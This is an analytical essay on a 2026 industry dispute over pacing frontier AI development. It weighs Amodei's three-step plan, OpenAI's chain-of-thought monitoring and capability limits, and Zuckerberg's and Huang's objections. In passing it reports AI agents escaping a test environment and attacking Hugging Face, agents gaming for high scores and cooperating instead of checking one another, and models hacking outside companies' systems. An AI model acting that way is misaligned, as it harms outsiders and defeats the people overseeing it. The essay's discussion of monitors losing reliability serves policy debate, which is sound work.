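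The last premise is that companies keep their relative positions if they all slow down by the same amount, whereas a company that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up or pull further ahead. Companies that slow down together may all earn less from new models for a while, but none loses customers to another because it was careful. Amodei's promise that nobody need sacrifice commercial advantage is therefore about relative position, and it holds only if every important competitor joins.

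A coordinated slowdown would also benefit the leading company more than one trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Unless common limits left slower companies some room to catch up, those companies would have good reason not to take part.

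### The three steps

Amodei's plan consists of embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies and global coordination. He does not insist on this order and expects some parts to be much harder than others.

The embedded evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, because a model can become dangerous before anyone releases it. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic would give the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and access mostly comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would also have the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

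Amodei considers this the key step for verification. Companies that agree to limits will want to know that the others are keeping to them, and none will accept a rival's word. But a company could give evaluators complete access and still advance as fast as it can, so Anthropic's immediate commitment to evaluators was not yet a commitment to slow down.

The limits would come from the second step, in which developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on how fast unchecked progress may go. In September Amodei wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily while governments worked on laws, because legislation takes time. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold these discussions. Constantin reported that governments only had to permit the discussions, not take part in them.

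By November he wanted the government to do much more. His second essay mainly outlined legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. thezvi quoted his view that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". This position is consistent with the September essay, which already called on governments to require evaluators, but it relies less on what companies might agree among themselves.

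The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express, Amodei would start with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. An agreed speed limit on recursive self-improvement could come later. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify, and he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China in the meantime.

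### OpenAI's version of the argument

Altman agreed with Amodei in September, but their companies' positions were less alike than this made them look. OpenAI's leaders had been developing their own argument, which focuses more on monitoring and the concentration of power, and they still give governments a smaller role than Amodei does.

Pachocki's essay rests more on developers' declining ability to check their models than on any one incident. Because there is no theory of how models extend their training to new situations, he thinks checking whether alignment techniques have worked is arguably even more important than the techniques themselves. OpenAI checks mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. The company rewards results in training but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive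 to conceal a bad plan in its reasoning.

Ordinary progress is making this method less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes researchers can repair or supplement the method, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

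A developer that can no longer tell whether its model is aligned has a reason to hold back even if the model has never caused any harm. This is a firmer basis for a slowdown than Amodei's warning about a botnet, because it doesn't depend on predicting what a swarm of agents could do within a year.

Pachocki considered the strongest argument against slowing down to be that defenders will need powerful models to secure computer systems and to stop rogue agents as they act, which is a reason to train smarter models quickly. He accepted this but wrote that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. He recommended directing AI research towards better alignment and monitoring, and coordinating a slowdown when confidence in them falls short. He thought no laboratory had done enough on either to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

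Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI itself directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he stressed that he was not recommending a great acceleration for the research community as a whole. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to eventually become mandatory and be enforced by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

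Altman reposted the essay and called it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. About a week later, he wrote that pacing at OpenAI would mean going more slowly than the company could, but not stopping. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that a step is safe enough to take, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to increase capabilities significantly. Earlier safety policies had focused on the release of finished models. Altman thought companies now needed tools for the development stage and could start on them without new laws.

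Altman named two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong, The Free Press Journal reported. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could use AI to impose its will on everyone else. Amodei worries about authoritarian states, but Altman also had a rival laboratory in mind. Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026) summarised an October interview in which he rejected the idea that, to avoid the risks, a single San Francisco laboratory should control the technology and hand out its benefits. He thought the world would have to accept some harm in exchange for the benefits and for people's freedom to decide for themselves.

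Infostart presented this as a lasting difference between OpenAI and Anthropic over regulation. It is an unfair description of Amodei's plan, since his three steps would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. Altman's worry still has some merit, because strict safety requirements could leave only a few companies able to build the most capable models. Any plan for limits needs to address that risk, and Amodei's September premises do not.

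Altman spoke more strongly about control during the autumn. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported that he told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. In November he and Brockman spoke against gradually handing control to AI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quoted Altman as saying that it would be "very bad" if developers treated the next four years as they had treated the last four.

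On 30 November they turned this into a proposal to limit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the post OpenAI published, the limit could rise as people became more capable or as safety methods improved. They also proposed a series of capability thresholds, which a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people could still monitor the model.

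Amodei wants to limit how fast capabilities grow so that safety work has time to catch up. His September argument would give no reason to keep going slowly after that. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far capabilities go, and their reason would still apply if the alignment problem were solved. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their proposal is more radical than Amodei's on this point, but much less developed. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

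Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that OpenAI's leaders had not said where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They also gave governments no specific role. Diario TI saw this as their main difference from Amodei, who would let the law decide, while OpenAI would rely on an agreement among laboratories.

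OpenAI once expected governments to do more. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of capabilities to a certain rate each year, backed by a new international organisation. For the most powerful systems, they envisaged an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the right to inspect and to demand audits. Apart from its reliance on an international body, the proposal is closer to what Amodei now wants than to OpenAI's November post. Altman still sees a role for government and welcomes a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

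The difference is small for the next few months, because both men want companies to begin voluntarily, but it becomes large if a developer refuses to join or breaks its word. Altman and Brockman acknowledged this problem when they wrote that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that it had paused some of its own work in September, which hurt its competitive position. Under a voluntary agreement, OpenAI would know what its partners had promised, but companies outside the agreement would not be bound by it, and Zuckerberg had already said that Meta saw no need for a coordinated approach. Amodei has the better answer to this problem, but it depends on a law that Congress had not passed, and the president opposed a slowdown.

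### What Hassabis and Musk endorsed

Neither Hassabis nor Musk had accepted much of Amodei's plan, though news reports in September often listed them as supporters. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" and that the "details need working through", The Business Times reported. He thus agreed with the aim of slowing down, and he heads one of the few laboratories that could make a slowdown work. But neither phrase commits Google to admitting evaluators or observing any limit. Nearly all the difficulty of a slowdown lies in the details he left open, such as how to measure progress and who would enforce a limit.

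When Musk replied "Dario is right", he did not specify whether he meant the diagnosis, the three steps or both. He does not expect research itself to slow, so xAI could keep training new models as fast as before without contradicting his endorsement. Outlook India judged in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither Musk's reply nor Altman's was a full endorsement. Altman's was still worth more than the other two because it came with a promise that outsiders could later check.

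Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal. These public endorsements had some value, because a company that has endorsed the aim will find it harder to dismiss the subject when someone proposes a specific limit. But by mid-September only Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators, and none of these supporters had agreed to a particular rate of progress.

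### The objection that pacing is too weak

Alberto observed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that reactions to the September essay ranged from the charge that it was marketing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to the complaint that pacing was nowhere near enough. People who say pacing is not enough usually accept Amodei's account of the danger, but they think it calls for a pause.

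The odds of catastrophe given by people inside the companies make this argument hard to dismiss. Amodei has previously put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is more than 10 per cent. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes a post in which he also wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Altman told Fortune that it was unacceptable to take even a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

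Amodei gave three reasons in November for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

Competition with authoritarian countries is a strong objection to a pause by one company or one country. It does not apply to a pause that China joined and both sides could verify. Amodei doubts that this kind of verification is possible, but he hopes that countries might one day agree on a speed limit for AI self-improvement, which would also need inspectors. A halt would be easier to check in one respect, because any large training run would break it, whereas a speed limit would allow some runs and forbid others. But cheating on a halt could bring a larger advantage, so a country would want more certainty before agreeing to one. These problems suggest that a global pause would be difficult to arrange, but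 they do not make it undesirable.

The benefits matter to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Faster progress might save people who would die during a pause. Pacing also delays cures, though by less, and Amodei accepts that delay because he thinks it will make a disaster less likely. Whether pacing is better than pausing therefore depends on how much danger remains when developers continue at a moderate speed.

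Amodei argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". This is the least supported part of his argument. The first claim is plausible, since a company can train and test a model carelessly or carefully. But that does not show that the most careful methods available are good enough for models much more capable than today's, and Hubinger's admission suggests that they are not good enough yet.

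Mowshowitz argued in thezvi on 2 December that Amodei had to believe good operations and moderate caution would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if they do. He found no explanation of why Amodei believed this, or of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong and then stop, as he has promised to do. He also wanted Amodei to answer a question from the blogger Scott Alexander about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part. If Amodei said yes, his only objection to a pause would be that it isn't feasible. Answering no would mean that he preferred to continue even without rivals, and he would then owe the public a much fuller case for safety.

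Other critics dispute how much time safety requires. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He did not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI's help. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, he concluded that an international agreement was probably necessary. He proposed pausing AI research as soon as possible, using the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and negotiating. If China proved determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

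Lifland also estimated how much delay Amodei's more concrete measures would cause. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help improve its successors. Lifland estimated that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If that version applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of office work by about four. Anthropic also delayed one pretraining run by six weeks, which by Lifland's estimate set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

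These are median results from one group's model, and Lifland stressed that they are very uncertain. He thought the estimated pretraining delay was slightly too low, and he considered the waiting periods useful. Other limits in Amodei's framework could add to the delay. Even so, the longest of these estimated delays is less than half a year, while the argument for a slowdown is about what developers could do with an extra year or two.

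Pacing has a more modest defence. In July Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine, in a remark quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. On this reading, pacing is meant to prevent a sudden burst of self-improvement, and progress could continue at something like its present speed. This would be valuable even if it delayed the average new model by only a few weeks, because people would remain involved in each stage of development and could notice when something went wrong. But it would give safety researchers little extra time, so its supporters cannot also defend it by claiming that a year or two of work would greatly reduce the risk.

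Amodei's premises therefore make a stronger case for slowing down than for slowing down by only this much. If researchers can learn a great deal from current models, a longer delay should teach them more, at least until the returns diminish. The fear of losing to China limits how long the United States can delay alone. But Amodei has not explained why a modest pace is better than a temporary halt within that limit, or why he would decline a longer halt if China could be trusted to observe it too.

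### The race to the top

The cautious critics also complain that Anthropic helps drive the race it warns about. Amodei responds with his theory of a "race to the top", in which a responsible company can improve its competitors by competing with them. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and when its reputation for a responsible practice attracts staff, rivals copy the practice to keep up.

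When a recruit joins because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He denies that the theory means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei admits "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over other companies, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but that its record still supports the strategy. He wrote that the company had several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

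Recent events give the theory some support. OpenAI quickly promised to admit embedded evaluators, before any law required it. This is the kind of imitation he describes, although OpenAI also had its own reasons after the July incident.

Evaluators are a favourable case, however, because a company that admits them gives up some convenience and secrecy but can still train models at full speed. A slower pace is much harder to spread by example, because a rival that declines to copy it gains ground. Job candidates may admire restraint, but many customers will buy the better model. By calling for coordination and then for legislation, Amodei tacitly acknowledges that the race to the top cannot slow development by itself.

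Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is running two races at once. Its effort to build the most capable model encourages others to compete harder, and he regards the safety practices it offers them as still woefully inadequate. To show that Anthropic's existence reduces the overall risk, as he claims it can, Amodei would have to compare how much the company has improved other companies' practices with how much it has accelerated AI development. His November essay contains no estimate of either. An estimate would be difficult to make, since nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without its main rival.

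A footnote in the same essay weakens the case for staying in front. Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not the leader, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore try to match the best public models without surpassing them. It would keep much of its appeal to recruits and most of its influence over other companies' practices, while adding less to the competitive pressure on them. A defender of staying in front could answer that governments listen more closely to a leader, and that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. But a company just behind the frontier would still have very capable models to study, and by Amodei's account researchers still have far more to learn from those models than they have learned so far.

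None of this refutes the case for a coordinated slowdown, which would be just as strong from someone with no stake in Anthropic, but it does affect how much other developers should rely on Anthropic's restraint before any agreement exists. The company released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 between Amodei's two essays.

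## The argument against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg and Huang both oppose a coordinated slowdown, but for different reasons. Zuckerberg thinks developers already have good reasons to hold back when a model needs more work, and that restricting AI could leave too much power with a few companies. Huang doubts that there is any extreme danger that would justify slowing down, and wants development to go as fast as possible. Someone who accepts Zuckerberg's argument could still think that most developers should move more slowly, but someone who accepts Huang's would have little reason to think so.

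### Zuckerberg's case for a self-set pace

Amodei treats capabilities and alignment as separate, with capabilities ahead. Zuckerberg disputes this. In his post of 15 September, quoted by Business Standard, he wrote that trust and alignment were "quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that distinguish one model from another. An agent that reads a person's messages and spends their money is little use unless its owner can trust it, so a company that neglects alignment will have a worse product. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. If he is right, competition speeds up safety work too, and a slowdown isn't needed for alignment to catch up.

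Zuckerberg's reasoning in the post comes from *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay he signed on 10 August. The essay defines alignment in an unusual way, as an agent sharing the goals of the person using it, within legal and safety limits. He complains that most developers use alignment to enforce one central set of values, and gives the example of a model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so if billions one day use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

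Zuckerberg told NBC News in late September that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He said a laboratory that finds a problem should take whatever time it needs internally, as he says Meta did with Muse. Letting each laboratory decide has a practical advantage over a common speed limit, because the engineers training a model know more about its faults than rivals or officials do, and a common limit would hold back a well-monitored training run as much as a careless one.

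Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, makes much the same case but puts more emphasis on outside checks. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* quotes him asking for "a strong governance framework across training and deployment", with external evaluators and independent oversight of the safety criteria for launching a model. He adds that developers in democratic countries face significant liability if their models cause harm.

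On 13 September Wang had also said that people should be able to trust powerful AI to work towards their goals without unwanted side effects, according to *Meta首席AI官：AI能力加速发展，行业需审慎前行* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇. This standard may be stricter than Zuckerberg's, because side effects often harm people who aren't using the agent.

### What customers will pay for

Customers do punish some kinds of misalignment. An agent that invents results or ignores instructions wastes a customer's time, and the customer can switch to a competitor. These everyday faults may also share a cause with more dangerous ones. In July, OpenAI's agents seem to have pursued a high score by any available means, and an agent with that habit might also fake a finished task for a paying customer. A company that trained the habit away to please its customers would also make its agents less likely to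 attack outsiders. This is the best reason to think the market protects people other than the customer.

But customers mainly pay for agents that do what they ask, and sometimes an agent harms somebody other than its owner. An agent might break into a supplier's database to get its owner a better price, and the owner might never find out, or might be pleased. Car buyers willingly pay for good brakes, but it took laws to make them pay for cleaner exhausts, because the fumes mostly harm other people.

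The known incidents are of this kind. Hugging Face was not using the agents that attacked it. A Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his essay (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after accidentally gaining access to the internet. Google said the model stopped once it recognised that the systems were real, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*. These breaches happened during testing, so customers had no product to reject.

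Business customers may be stricter than individuals, since a firm whose agent hacks a supplier could be sued. But then the argument depends on liability, because the firm is responding to the threat of a lawsuit.

Zuckerberg's inference from adoption to alignment is weaker still. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, yet Meta agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about possible harm to children and teenagers, The Express Tribune reported. The case is a reason to doubt that heavy use shows a product is good for its users, although a settlement does not prove the claims. People also judge an agent by the behaviour they can see, and Pachocki worries that even developers are losing the ability to predict what a model will do from its visible reasoning.

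### What liability can deter

If a company has to pay for the damage its agents do to outsiders, it has a reason to prevent that damage even when its customers don't care. The social media settlement offers some support for this, since it would require Meta to set a daily usage limit for teenagers and strengthen its age checks, as well as pay a very large sum. But PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in a single quarter, so the whole payment is less than a month of that revenue.

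Liability works worst when the damage is more than the developer can pay. Suppose an accident would cause $500 billion of damage, which is within the range Amodei fears from a botnet, and the developer could pay $100 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution that costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save society $5 billion on average. It would save the developer only $1 billion, because the developer would never pay the other $400 billion. A developer that considered only its own costs would therefore skip the precaution.

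Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It affects a start-up more than a company as rich as Meta, and it is worst for an accident that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. Executives would die in such an accident too, which gives them a motive to be careful that no court could strengthen. But people who put the chance of such a disaster above 10 per cent have continued to build AI despite that motive.

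Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. In passages from his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, he writes that companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. But he disagrees with people who think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei, because he thinks liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

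To decide whether a developer took "reasonable care", a court also has to ask what a careful company would have done, and in a field this new there may be no settled answer. A developer that followed the same weak practices as its rivals might owe little, even after a disaster. Regulations on testing and monitoring would give courts a clearer standard, which could make liability more effective.

The best answer to Amodei is to strengthen liability. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance and let courts award much higher damages for a small accident that might easily have been a large one. Under these rules, the July break-out would have been very expensive for OpenAI, even though it did little economic damage. An insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect a developer before covering it, and would charge a careless one more. This would slow the companies that most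 need it, without anyone choosing a speed for the whole industry.

Insurance would still be hard to provide for the largest risks, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones. For moderate accidents, though, insurance is a serious alternative to limiting the speed of AI development. It would require a new law, so it goes further than leaving each company to decide for itself.

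### Self-improvement and computing power

Zuckerberg says Meta already follows his advice on recursive self-improvement by committing the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people. Asianet Newsable reports that Wang calls the race towards self-improvement one of the riskiest ways for people to lose control of powerful models.

Zuckerberg argued in Meta's August essay that a company cannot easily stay out of the race. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he wrote, any laboratory that does not give them a substantial amount of computing power "will inherently fall behind". He imagined a system that learned to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. With 1 per cent of the world's computing power, such a system would have slightly more effective power than the other 99 per cent combined, and it could become the single dominant superintelligence that he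 most wants to prevent.

His solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build so much capacity that they can stay competitive in self-improvement with a minority of it and use the rest to carry out people's instructions. The example of the hundredfold gain undermines this plan. If improvements that large are possible, who finds them first and whether others obtain them soon afterwards matter more than how a company divides its computing power. A company that put 30 per cent of an enormous budget into self-improvement would still be racing, even though it could say it was keeping Meta's promise.

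The dilemma is also a good argument for coordination. If each laboratory has to pursue self-improvement because the others will, none can decline alone, but all might accept a common limit. Zuckerberg himself partly endorsed coordination when he wrote that if self-improving systems gave any indication of harmful behaviour, "we should coordinate and adjust appropriately". Six weeks later he told NBC that the industry did not need coordination. The two statements are compatible if he thinks no self-improving system has yet behaved harmfully. But companies that wait for such behaviour before working out how to coordinate will have to agree on limits and inspections during an emergency.

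### The concentration of power

Zuckerberg's other main objection to restricting AI would hold even if markets and courts were weak. He thinks people disagree too much about how to live for any single superintelligence to be good for all of them, and that safety comes from competing interests checking one another. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unjust cases, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He considers it most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even in the name of safety.

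An agreement among the leading developers could move the industry in that direction. The companies that negotiated it would have the most influence over the rules, and smaller rivals would have to pay for evaluators and safety cases out of much lower revenues. Kitson reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a joint standards body. He read Zuckerberg's call for more kinds of evaluators as a tacit criticism of Anthropic, whose critics say it prefers evaluators with close links to the company. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

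The strength of this objection depends on what an agreement would restrict. A promise to delay releases would widen the gap between the models companies have and the models the public can use, as Zuckerberg fears. Amodei is more concerned with training and with what companies do internally, and his proposed waiting period would restrict something close to the private use that Zuckerberg finds most dangerous. Having no agreement could also concentrate power, since Zuckerberg himself says the first company to master self-improvement might leave all the others behind.

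Zuckerberg's theory also depends on AI agents checking one another, but in July OpenAI's agents cooperated instead. Billions of personal agents built on a few underlying models might share faults and fail in the same way at the same time. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this, because he would like several developers to offer models with different values.

Spreading a capability widely also doesn't always help the defender. In a lawsuit, each side can answer the other and a judge decides between them, but a person who releases a dangerous pathogen could harm millions before anyone responds. Zuckerberg recommends humility about this risk because there are few precedents. He proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster development of treatments, and would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. But waiting for a harmful example is a poor plan, because the first one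 could be a pandemic.

TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* pointed out that Zuckerberg promises everyone access to advanced AI but does not say that everyone should be free to develop it. If billions of people relied on agents that Meta ran, Meta would have a great deal of power. Zuckerberg offers two safeguards. Users would have a private mode that even Meta could not see into, and the company's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models. These are worthwhile limits, but Meta would still decide what the agents could do and how much computing power they received.

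### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are a better answer to that criticism, because people can run them without the developer's permission. Meta announced in August that it was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would soon release a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) described them as the largest American open-source models. Zuckerberg also thinks openness improves security, since more people can find and fix weaknesses. He said that companies dealing with incidents like the Hugging Face attack had relied on open models to patch their systems.

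An agreement on pace could harm open-weight models even if it didn't mention them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can promise to monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people have copies, and the developer can no longer keep those promises. Rules that required continuing control would therefore make open release impossible, leaving only companies that sell access to their models.

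The rules don't have to reach that far. If they applied only to frontier models, developers could keep releasing smaller or older ones, and slower progress at the frontier would give open models time to catch up. The conflict would begin when an open model became capable enough for the rules to cover it. The argument against releasing it would then be strong, because developers can't take back a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Zuckerberg would reply that defenders have more computing power than criminals and can get more out of the same model. That argument is more convincing for software, where a repair can spread to millions of computers within days, than for biology.

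Zuckerberg's reliance on liability is also hard to reconcile with open release. If Meta had to pay for whatever strangers did with a model it no longer controlled, it would have little reason to release one. If it never had to pay, liability would not make it more careful, and victims could sue only the strangers, who might be unable to pay or impossible to find. Courts could compromise by holding a developer responsible for what it should have discovered before release. They would then have to decide how much testing was enough, which is one of the questions Amodei wants to settle through legislation.

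### Huang's case for faster development

Huang argues for speed more directly than any other executive in the dispute. His company, Nvidia, now develops AI systems as well as chips, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). He explained his reasons at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay.

Jensen Huang distinguished technical faults from predictions of doom, the Vietnamese site Soha reported in *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*. He said engineers can trace a real fault to its cause, repair it and prevent it from recurring, using sealed test environments and independent checks similar to financial audits. In his view, the probabilities given for AI destroying civilisation have no scientific basis. He recalled earlier alarms that had not come true on schedule, including claims that AI would replace radiologists and quickly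 take over 90 per cent of software code.

The code example is a poor one. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This is only one company, and the original forecast may well have been too early. But it came true late at a leading developer, which is a reason not to dismiss such forecasts altogether.

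Huang also described recursive self-improvement as a combination of familiar methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data. He said that engineers who use AI to write code or improve an algorithm are doing what any manufacturer does with new technology on a production line. He added that self-improvement inside a laboratory is separate from the products the laboratory sells, which have to pass strict controls.

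METR found that AI at Anthropic still mostly assists human researchers, so the comparison with a production line fits the present fairly well. It fits full self-improvement less well, since better factory machines do not usually design their own successors. The separation between laboratory and product is the weakest part of his argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so inspecting a finished product would not have stopped them.

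Later that week, Huang repeated that companies should go "as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else" but never ship unsafe products, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He also put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at "0 per cent", as King (2026) reported in *There's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030*. In the full interview, he said frightening people was unnecessary and irresponsible, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka kıyamet senaryoları gerçekçi değil, 2030'da dünyanın sonu gelmeyecek*.

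Dina (2026) objected in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that the developers do not put the risk at zero. They publish risk estimates and capability thresholds because they are uncertain. Like the forecasts he criticises, Huang's zero is not supported by any experiment. His argument would be better if he said that nobody knows the probability and that companies should therefore act on the faults they have found.

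At the summit, Huang had also said that laboratories could slow down or pause without waiting for the government when they felt they were losing control of their work, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*. Dina thought this was the opposite of what he told CBS four days later. The two statements are consistent if he means that laboratories should normally move fast and slow down only when they feel they are losing control.

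Huang went further on *The Ezra Klein Show*, saying that if laboratories insist their products cannot be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down", as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*. This is a fair challenge to people who warn about losing control of AI while they build it. Anthropic and OpenAI would answer that they can manage today's models but are not sure they could manage much stronger ones. Huang's rule would do little to help such a company, because it applies only once control is already failing.

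### The cost of delayed benefits

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of better AI. Huang expects faster economic growth and more scientific breakthroughs. Zuckerberg, who isn't asking for maximum speed, expects AI to give everyone a personal tutor and create more jobs over time. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects AI to make that possible much sooner. Their organisation Biohub has released open models of cells and proteins that researchers use to design drugs.

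About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent one in ten of those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to about three million deaths that could have been prevented, or roughly 0.04 per cent of the world's population. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent, removing a hundredth of the risk would be more than enough. Huang puts the chance at zero, at least for this decade, so on his view the delay would only cause deaths.

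The disagreement about benefits is therefore largely a disagreement about danger. But the calculation favors a slowdown too much, because nobody can measure whether six months would change the risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points, and a delay could even increase the risk if a less careful developer took the lead. Huang's complaint about unscientific probabilities is much stronger against this calculation than as a reason to dismiss the danger completely.

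Amodei argued at Dreamforce that a slowdown would sacrifice fewer benefits than people think. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported him saying that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value they could get from AI even if it stopped improving. If that guess is right, better use of existing models could bring 10 to 20 times today's benefits. This is plausible for office work, where companies often take years to reorganise around a new tool, but it would help less for a patient whose disease only a stronger model could learn to treat.

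Even in medicine, delaying a model by six months would not necessarily delay a cure by six months. New drugs must go through trials and regulatory approval, and Zuckerberg himself wants regulators to streamline both to keep up with discoveries made with AI. Where approval is the main obstacle, speeding it up would help patients sooner than releasing a model earlier would, without making AI harder to control.

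Zuckerberg would also rather help defenders prepare than delay releases. In Meta's essay he proposes that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in training, and lend it engineers to secure critical systems. Officials could then repair weaknesses before criminals had the finished model, and the public would hardly have to wait. He is wary of longer delays because he thinks the United States could lose its lead over foreign rivals by holding back releases for even a month, but he accepts that extra time may be safer when the lead is more than a few months. Early access would help against hackers but would do less about a model that misbehaves during training, unless the officials studying the checkpoints also had the power to stop the training.

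## How assumptions about rivals change the best choice

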